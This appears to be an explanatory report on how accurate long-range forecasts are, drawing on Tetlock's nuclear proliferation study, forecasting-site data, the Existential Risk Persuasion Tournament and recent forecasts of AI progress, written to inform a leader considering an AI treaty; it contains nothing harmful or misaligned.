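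The study compares two schools of thought. Radical sceptics believe that long-range political forecasting is futile. They argue that small disturbances change the course of history, that nobody can measure them precisely enough to predict the result, and that anyone who seems to have long-range foresight has been lucky. Moderate meliorists accept that accuracy falls with time but think it falls at different speeds for different subjects. In their view, some political arrangements tend to correct themselves when disturbed, which should make some outcomes predictable to a knowledgeable person. The meliorists therefore expect specialists to keep an advantage over other educated people at long range, at least on some subjects, while the sceptics expect no difference.

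### Questions chosen to give forecasters a chance

Tetlock and colleagues chose questions of intermediate difficulty, about what they call slow-motion variables, which change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Harder questions, such as who will be US president in 25 years, would have favoured the sceptics, and easier ones, such as whether Pakistan is likelier than Ireland to build a nuclear bomb, would have favoured the meliorists. The researchers compare the task to that of a structural engineer, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can say how the risk depends on the slope and the soil.

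Two subjects met the requirement. On nuclear proliferation, forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with at least one verifiable test explosion. The candidates ranged from North Korea and Iran to Sweden, and included terrorist groups. On borders, forecasters judged 40 possible secessions and boundary changes, such as Quebec leaving Canada or a change in the Russia-Ukraine border. Both groups answered the proliferation questions, but only the 1997 group answered the border questions.

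Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 participants counted as proliferation specialists because they said they had spent a good portion of their careers on nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997 a specialist had to have written on the subject. Eleven people qualified for proliferation and nine for borders, and a person could qualify for both. Those who had not written on a subject counted as educated generalists on it.

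Forecasters chose probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, spending about a minute on each country. Each probability covered the whole period up to the deadline, so a 25-year probability could never be lower than the 5-year one.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules. The no-change baseline assigns every event a probability of 0, so its Brier score equals the share of events that happen. The other rule assigns the true base rate for each period, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Over 25 years, the base rate was 12% for proliferation (5 changes in 42 questions) and 23% for borders (9 in 40). At that horizon, the no-change baseline scores 0.12 and 0.23, and the base-rate rule scores about 0.105 and 0.174.

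### Specialists did better on one subject of the two

The averages below cover all three horizons. For discrimination, unlike the other two columns, higher is better.

| | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Proliferation, others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

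On proliferation, the specialists' average error was about 40% lower than the other forecasters'. Nearly all of this advantage came from discrimination, the ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't, on which the specialists scored twice as high. They also beat the base-rate rule, even though it used information about outcomes that was unavailable when they made their forecasts.

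Tetlock and colleagues had wondered whether specialists would overestimate the risk of proliferation more than other forecasters, since their careers depend on proliferation being a danger. Both groups overestimated the risk on average, but the specialists did so less. When specialists put a country's chance of going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

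Specialists showed no advantage on borders, and the small difference in the table could easily be chance. Both groups beat the base-rate rule, scoring about 0.15 on their 25-year forecasts compared with 0.174 for the rule, so people who followed the news knew something about which borders would move.

The proliferation specialists' score of 0.034 is far below the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench only because the specialists' questions were easier. Most of the countries were never going to test a bomb, and a forecaster who knew only the base rate would have scored under 0.08.

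### Whether an edge at five years lasted

Forecasters' error grew with the horizon on both subjects, but about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on proliferation. Each additional year added about 0.005 to the Brier score on borders and 0.002 on proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues note that accuracy fell faster on the subject where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

For the leader, this is the most useful result in the study because it suggests a way to judge long-range forecasts before their outcomes are known. If specialists forecast better than other people at five years, they probably know about something that lasts, such as which governments want a nuclear bomb and can build one, and that knowledge should still help at 25 years. There is little reason to expect a later advantage from specialists who have none at five years. The proliferation scores fit this pattern. Specialists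 scored about 0.02 at five years and the others about 0.03. Given their overall averages, the gap at the two longer horizons must have been nearer 0.03, so the specialists' advantage grew.

That is partial evidence for transfer, but only within one subject and from one horizon to another. Two subjects are a very small sample for a rule about subjects. The groups were also sorted by profession rather than by their earlier scores, whereas the leader's machine has a good score but no profession.

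Part of the 2.5-fold difference in speed also comes from the questions and would have appeared whoever made the forecasts. Borders changed more often than nuclear status, so even the base-rate rule does worse on them. By 25 years, its error is 1.7 times as large on borders as on proliferation.

The same effect makes it hard to say how much accuracy fell. Over a longer period, more countries have time to change, so the base rate moves further from zero. The proliferation questions are a clear example.

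| Period | Changes in 42 questions | Score of the base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 0.023 |
| 10 years | 4 | 0.086 |
| 25 years | 5 | 0.105 |

Between the 5-year and 25-year periods, the rule's error rose by about 0.08 and the forecasters' error rose by about half as much. The forecasters' lead over the rule widened because almost nothing had happened by the five-year mark, which had left them little opportunity to outperform it.

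The dates of the nuclear tests also weaken the claim to 25-year foresight. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan's test came a year after the 1997 forecasts, yet it counts as a success for anyone who gave it a high 25-year probability. Of the five changes in the 25-year set, only North Korea's, measured from 1988, took more than ten years to arrive. Most of the specialists' correct forecasts about the second decade were that nothing would change. A treaty that holds for twenty years would also be a case of nothing changing, so this gives the leader some comfort, but such forecasts are much easier to get right than the timing or cause of a collapse.

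### Scoring histories that did not happen

The specialists may have been lucky in how history turned out. Tetlock and colleagues tested this by rescoring the same forecasts against different outcomes. They first consulted colleagues about which alternatives to the proliferation record were at least moderately plausible in hindsight, and the only one that qualified was Iran having acquired nuclear weapons.

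If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' advantage would have grown slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because they had worried more about Iran than the others had. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired them too, everyone's error would have risen sharply and the specialists' advantage would have shrunk to 0.36. On border questions, the specialists would still have had no significant advantage or disadvantage if any one of Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had broken away.

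The results were different for another 1997 question, the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists put it at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the other forecasters said 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists got the better score, an average of 0.01 against 0.06. A single attack between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73.

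The outcome is only slight evidence in the specialists' favor, even though they scored far better on this question. They gave war within 25 years an 11% chance and the others gave it 18%, so the two groups put the chance of peace at 89% and 82%. Peace was therefore only 1.09 times as likely on the specialists' view as on the others'. A reader who began with equal trust in the two groups should end up 52% confident in the specialists. More careful scoring would not strengthen this evidence, because it comes from a single quarter-century in which the war did not occur.

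Tetlock and colleagues conclude that top forecasters will lose their lead after a shock whenever they had been more dismissive of the risk than ordinary people were. They call this a logical truth, which no later study could overturn. They propose scoring forecasts of catastrophes by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. If an event occurs, this rule penalizes a near-zero forecast much more heavily than the Brier score does, since the Brier penalty can never exceed 1. The rule would discourage forecasters from dismissing small chances of disaster, but it would not show whether 11% or 18% had been the better estimate.

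The proliferation specialists' record so far also didn't help choose between the two groups' more distant forecasts, because these were nearly the same. At the 50-year horizon, the groups put the chance of nuclear war at 29% and 30%.

### Few forecasters and fewer events

The study's findings about proliferation all depend on India, Pakistan and North Korea. A specialist who gave those three high probabilities and the other countries low ones would have had an excellent record, whether their reasons were good or bad. The border changes were also clustered, with seven of the nine involving Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia, so a forecaster who was right about those three states would have predicted most of the changes.

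The statistical tests don't fully allow for this. They treat each country at each horizon as a separate observation, which gives 126 for proliferation. But a country's 5-, 10- and 25-year outcomes overlap, and the averages come from 15 specialists across both years.

The scale was also too coarse for rare events. Forecasters who thought a probability was closer to 0 than to 10% had to answer 0, and 65% of all answers were 0. The data therefore don't show whether someone who answered 0 thought the event was impossible or gave it a 4% chance. A leader would care most about that difference if a 4% risk would be intolerable. The difference has little effect on the Brier score but a large effect on the logarithmic score, for which the researchers had to replace every 0 with 1%.

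The researchers acknowledge most of these faults. Few people in 1988 expected to find any skill in forecasts 25 years ahead, so nobody designed the exercise with care. The researchers attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". An AI treaty would be the first of its kind, in a fast-changing field, and probably nobody would have chosen it as a slow-motion variable.

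The study also has not settled the argument between sceptics and meliorists. Sceptics can dismiss the proliferation result as a fluke or an easy case, and meliorists can blame the border result on weak methods or the wrong experts. Tetlock and colleagues want each side to state in advance how far a given result would change its view, and to stake its reputation on the answer. Until that happens, a fair reading is that the study somewhat weakens the sceptics' strongest claim, that long-range forecasting skill is impossible on every subject. How common such skill is remains unknown, and a study of two hand-picked subjects could not have shown it.

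Averaging many forecasters' answers improved accuracy most on 25-year forecasts, where it slightly outperformed a more elaborate method designed to merge forecasters' separate knowledge. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that at that range people disagreed mainly because of random error, which averaging removes. If so, combining several AI models' forecasts would also help, provided the models' errors are independent, since averaging can't remove a mistake they all share.

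### Why older forecasts are hard to grade

In 2019, while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which relies on long-range forecasts in deciding what to fund, Luke Muehlhauser looked for a larger record of such forecasts. People have long made them, but his review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that very little can be learned from past exercises.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. Forecasters in 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 and "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Later researchers found two sources to check it against, but the sources disagreed, and one counted from age 15.

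Even the forecasts that can be marked right or wrong seldom came with a probability. Getting half of them right is a poor record for a forecaster who was 90% sure of each, but a good one for a forecaster who was 50% sure. There is also usually no baseline for judging how difficult the correct forecasts were. The forecasters had little reason to try hard, since as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever went back to check the forecasts.

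Judged against that list, the 25-year study looks better than its sample sizes suggest. Although it is small, it gets a lot of attention because it had precise questions, numerical probabilities and baselines. Muehlhauser later added a note to the review pointing readers to it. He had also gone back to the figures in *Expert Political Judgment* that people cite for the claim that expert accuracy declines toward chance after five years, and found that the decline was smaller than he had assumed.

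### When accuracy seems to improve with distance

Public forecasting websites offer far more data, but over shorter periods. Dillon (2021), writing for the research group Rethink Priorities, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions on anything they like and judge the outcomes themselves. Dillon grouped the forecasts by horizon and calculated each group's Brier score, along with the score expected if every stated probability were exactly right.

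| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Scores are better at five years than at five months mostly because forecasters gave more extreme probabilities on the long-range questions, presumably since those questions had more obvious answers. The expected score, which depends only on how confident the forecasts were, falls by 0.020 from the top row to the bottom, while the actual score falls by 0.022. The gap between the two scores, which measures how far the probabilities were from the truth, hardly changes, so the table is not good evidence that people forecast better at longer range.

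On Metaculus, where moderators write or check the questions, the trend was the opposite, with the crowd scoring 0.151 for horizons under a year and 0.169 for horizons of five to ten years. The two sites differ in their users and rules as well as their questions, so comparing them doesn't show which trend is right.

Dillon suspects Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. Suppose forecasters' scores worsen from 0.05 at one year to 0.10 at ten years on questions about borders, and from 0.20 to 0.25 on close elections. If half the one-year questions and 90% of the ten-year ones are about borders, the average score improves from 0.125 to 0.115. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that ten-year forecasts are more accurate.

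A mixture like that is likely in practice. Someone writing a question for next month can ask about almost anything in the news, but a question for ten years ahead has to be about something that will still exist and still have an agreed measure, which favours stable things.

The pseudonymous researcher niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, separated the comparisons using data from the same two sites. Across questions, accuracy was almost unrelated to how long a question ran, though it was slightly higher on longer ones. Within a single question, forecasts made closer to the time it resolved were generally more accurate. The second comparison is the fairer test of how distance in time affects accuracy, because it holds the subject fixed.

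niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. For all PredictionBook forecasts taken together, one type of curve put the limit at 18 years and another put it at 75 days. With so few forecasts at long range, the answer depends almost entirely on the curve someone chooses to draw through the rest. A claim that forecasting "works" up to some number of years needs better data than these.

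The 25-year study compares horizons better than the websites do, because the same people judged the same countries at all three horizons. But difficulty can change even when the subject stays the same, as the growing number of nuclear tests showed. A comparison across horizons needs the same questions and a separate baseline for each period. Most of machine forecasters' resolved questions have short horizons, and the few long ones are those that settled early, so comparing scores across horizons would be misleading. A chart of a machine's Brier score against horizon, based on these questions, would be weak evidence of its accuracy at twenty years, whether the score rose or fell.

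Dillon did find one error on both sites that was larger on the long-range questions. Events happened less often than people forecast. Dillon fitted a correction to half of the forecasts made by the more experienced PredictionBook users. It lowers a stated 70% to about 64% for horizons under a year and to about 49% for horizons over five years. Dillon warns against taking the exact figures seriously, since the corrected forecasts were still not well calibrated at long range. The direction of the error is more credible, because every group of users made the same mistake, including those who had made more than 100 forecasts.

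### A million resolved questions

In October 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a much larger study, led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University. The team collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes its main finding that events given a probability of p% occurred about p% of the time.

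According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), an Israeli news report in Russian, the study's forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a question's life: their probabilities matched how often events occurred, even though much of the relevant information had yet to arrive. Accuracy then improved as the event approached, mainly because participants got better at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't.

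Early on, the crowd recognized how little it knew and gave cautious probabilities that proved about right on average. This calibration isn't evidence of foresight, because a market could achieve it by always giving the base rate, which would add no information, as Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* Decker prefers the Brier score and finds that markets beat most of the simple forecasts he compared them with, except those derived from sports betting, so crowds do have some knowledge.

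A quarter of a question's life is also a relative measure. On a four-week question, three weeks remain at that point. The data span ten years, so no forecast in them can have had a horizon as long as the treaty's. *The knowability of the future*, evidently an earlier version of the paper, nevertheless concluded that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract has a more modest conclusion, that pooled judgments contain meaningful information about uncertainty.

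Although the crowds were well calibrated overall, they consistently overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections, NEWSru.co.il reports. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average over a million questions, but they remain in the forecasts for each subject. An AI treaty involves both international relations and technology, so if these markets traded on a question such as whether a party will withdraw within the year, the leader would have reason to think the price too high.

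Dillon found that events at longer range also fell short of expectations, which is a reason to apply the same discount to a twenty-year forecast. The forecasts from 1988 and 1997 give mixed support for doing so. Forecasters overestimated proliferation, but they expected too little change in borders at every horizon, although that error was statistically significant only at five years. Marking every forecast down would have made the proliferation forecasts more accurate on average and the border forecasts less accurate.

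## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. Participants forecast how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2100, and they also answered questions that would resolve within two or three years. The institute could therefore check whether people who forecast well at short range held different views about the long-range dangers. The answer would interest a leader deciding how seriously to take the risks that an AI treaty is meant to reduce.

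The organisers knew that their methods were poorly suited to the subject. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly, and that short-run questions that are good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### How the tournament worked

Every participant estimated the probability of catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, both overall and from particular causes such as AI and nuclear war. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Participants also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost, and could choose to answer the rest.

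Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the tournament's four stages in *#200*, a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each contained both groups. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation during the tournament.

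The organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule. They also paid prizes to participants whose comments their teammates voted most useful. They could not wait until 2100 to pay bonuses, so on the longest-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which paid people for predicting what other skilled participants would say. The institute's main long-run figures come from a separate question about what participants themselves believed, and participants were not paid based on their answers to it.

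Neither group was a random sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

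### The gap between the groups

The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.5% |
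| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The groups were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI. On causes outside human control, such as asteroid strikes, they gave almost the same tiny probability. Karger takes this agreement as a sign that experts don't simply exaggerate every small risk. Both groups could start from the record of how often large asteroids have hit the Earth. There is no such record for extinction caused by AI, so they had to rely on their own views of how the world works.

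Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so a person's general sense of how fragile civilization is may have influenced all their answers.

The wording of a question can also change the estimates. The institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%, between the medians of the two groups in the tournament. When it gave the same people the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some respondents seem to have chosen the smallest number on the list, whatever it was, to show that they thought the risk was very low.

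As of the 2024 interview, nobody had repeated that experiment on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway. But the experiment gives some support to a 2023 argument in the newsletter Predictions that the tournament's long-range numbers are more like opinion polls than forecasts.

### How little the debate changed

Before participants saw one another's answers, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but only because the experts lowered their estimates. Their median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this change to persuasion, since participants were also following the news about AI.

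Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for confirmation of their existing views when outcomes are unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

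The contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts also has a more innocent explanation. Someone can roughly agree with everyone else about how fast AI will advance over the next two years and still think it is likely to end badly over the next eighty.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, several participants blamed the format, describing slow discussion threads, hastily written notes and replies that took more than a week to arrive. A smaller project suggests that better conditions would not have helped much. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgment, came to understand each other's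 arguments, but they hardly converged.

That project also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best of these questions could be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap that had started at roughly 25. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a disaster caused by AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about when a disaster would happen, which they could not settle with questions that resolve in two years.

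### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved (the 172 apparently counts each deadline separately). The resolved questions covered benchmarks and other measures of AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. They had horizons of up to nearly three years, longer than those in most tests of machine forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about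 the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

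A leader can apply the same rules without consulting anyone, although on a treaty that nobody has signed there is no trend to extend.

The equal scores of experts and superforecasters also hide errors in opposite directions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were closer on AI and further off on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

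Which group scores better on average therefore depends partly on how many questions the organisers wrote about each field. A tournament with more AI questions would probably have favoured the experts.

### What a correlation near zero means

The institute also sorted participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared each quarter's estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

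The institute compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with their estimates for 2100, because nobody can yet measure accuracy about 2100. The result therefore does not show that good short-range forecasters are bad at long range. The comparison can miss a large difference in long-range accuracy. Suppose four forecasters with good short-range accuracy put a risk at 2%, 3%, 3% and 4%, and four with poor short-range accuracy put it at 0%, 0%, 6% and 6%. Both groups average 3%, so the correlation between accuracy and estimate is zero. Yet if 3% is the right figure, the first group's individual estimates are much closer to it.

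The forecasters with the best short-run scores held a wide range of views about the long run, so a leader can't use the scores to decide whose long-run estimate to trust. Even a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run views would not have been enough. Suppose the most accurate quarter of forecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and the least accurate quarter at 5%. A leader could have preferred the lower figure only by assuming that short-run accuracy transfers to questions about 2100, which is the assumption the leader wanted to test.

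A real link between accuracy and belief could also have escaped notice. Almost everyone in the tournament was a good forecaster by ordinary standards, and a correlation shrinks when the people in a sample differ little on one of the two measures. If ρ is the correlation in a wider population, and the spread of accuracy in the sample is a fraction u of the spread in that population, the sample's correlation will be about

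r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

If the correlation among educated adults is 0.4 and accuracy varies half as much among participants, the correlation among participants is 0.21. The institute would observe an even weaker correlation, because a score on 38 questions or fewer partly reflects luck. If lasting differences in skill account for only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores, the observed correlation falls by half, to about 0.11.

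In a sample of 169, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a study this size would miss a link as weak as the one in the example more than 70% of the time. Among the 30 or so AI experts alone, the threshold would be about 0.36. The true values of ρ and u are unknown, but none of the figures in the example is far-fetched, so the institute's result is weak evidence that no link exists.

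The choice of questions made a link even harder to find. Before the outcomes were known, Karger and colleagues compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that the two groups gave much the same short-run forecasts. Similar forecasts get similar scores whatever happens, so Karger predicted in 2024 that the accuracy results would be muddled.

In the 25-year study of nuclear proliferation, early successes were at least on the same subject as the later questions. In the 2022 tournament, the early questions were about things like test scores and energy costs, while the late ones were about whether humanity would survive.

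### Four AI surprises, or one

The institute has published the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three asked about AI performance on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

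| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these outcomes 9.7% and AI experts gave them 24.6%. How badly this reflects on the superforecasters depends on how many separate mistakes they made. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures imply that the chance of all four was

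0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 in 100,000. Anyone whose forecasts made the actual course of events that unlikely should doubt the whole method behind them.

The outcomes were surely not independent, since larger models and better training raised performance on all four tasks. In the extreme case, a single trend in AI ability would determine all four outcomes, and AI would reach the other three scores whenever it won Olympiad gold by 2025. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the least likely one, 2.3%. An outcome that unlikely is still a surprise, but someone who answers forty unrelated questions should expect about one surprise of that size.

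The comparison with the experts changes in the same way. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' figures imply a joint chance of 0.2%, about 65 times the superforecasters'. If one trend drove them all, the experts' chance was 8.6%, less than four times the superforecasters'. A reader who began with equal trust in the two groups on AI progress should end up over 98% confident in the experts in the independent case, and 79% confident if there was only one trend. (The figures are group medians, so perhaps no single participant held all four.)

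Statisticians allow for overlap of this kind by calculating an effective number of observations. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of c with one another, the questions tell as much about a forecaster's average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones would. With an average correlation of 0.2, the tournament's 38 resolved questions are worth between four and five. Anyone who happened to be optimistic about AI in 2022 gained on all the AI questions at once, and may owe a high rank to one good guess.

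The same doubt applies to the records of machine forecasters. One war or one fall in share prices can decide dozens of ForecastBench's questions. A model that underestimates the chance of a crisis will do well on all of those questions in a calm year and badly in a year of crisis. The number of questions behind a score therefore overstates the evidence, unless someone has worked out how many separate events decided the answers.

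Superforecasters' mistakes about the speed of AI progress are some reason to trust them less on AI in general, but those mistakes explain only part of the disagreement about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that with this assumption the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 increased from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts' median increased from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

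The remaining dispute was about what advanced AI would do and how people would respond. Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that people would defend themselves, and that nobody would put a risky system in charge of critical infrastructure. Their opponents replied that AI might improve itself until such obstacles no longer mattered, and that people would hand over control because it was efficient. AI's scores on mathematics problems provide little evidence about which side is right.

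### What the 2030 questions can test

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. The institute can then compare the same people's accuracy at two or three years with their accuracy at eight. That will test transfer better than comparing accuracy with beliefs about 2100, although eight years is less than half the term of the leader's treaty.

Several of the 2030 questions are about AI's effects on the economy, including the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US output from software and information services. Others again cover hydrogen costs, carbon capture, and solar and wind power, where both groups were too optimistic about 2024. The institute will also count international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths (both groups expected about two) and check whether any use of nuclear weapons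 has caused significant casualties.

Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and domain experts gave 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one (0.99 to 0.91). The question could therefore improve the experts' reputation much more than the superforecasters'.

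Like the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war, the forecasts of catastrophe will reveal little about which group is more accurate unless a catastrophe happens. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and AI experts put it at 0.35%, so if none happens by then, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.003 to one. The institute plans to measure accuracy again in 2050, by which time a twenty-year treaty signed now would have expired or collapsed.

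## Forecasts of AI progress, 2021 to 2026

The four AI results that surprised superforecasters in the 2022 tournament could all stem from one underestimated trend, so a fairer test is whether forecasters did better once they had seen how fast AI was moving. The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting forecasts for such a test since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel includes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy work, plus 60 superforecasters.

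### How far off each group was

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, but only a little. Todd had joined LEAP in August 2025, so he could also check his own forecasts.

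| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
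| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The evaluation group METR estimates the task lengths from the time a skilled person would need. Todd had expected more progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel did, so the typical forecast was even further off than his.

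Todd compares each group's central forecast with the actual figure and gives no Brier scores. His ranking of the groups is plausible, but several of his measures would rise together if one generation of models turned out better than expected, so his table provides fewer independent tests than it has rows.

Todd is also generous to company leaders. He says that what they promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months. At the slow end, it took three times as long as promised, a delay that would matter a great deal to a government preparing for the event.

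Forecasters most clearly underestimated what the models can do. But most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. His own forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

### The 5% forecast

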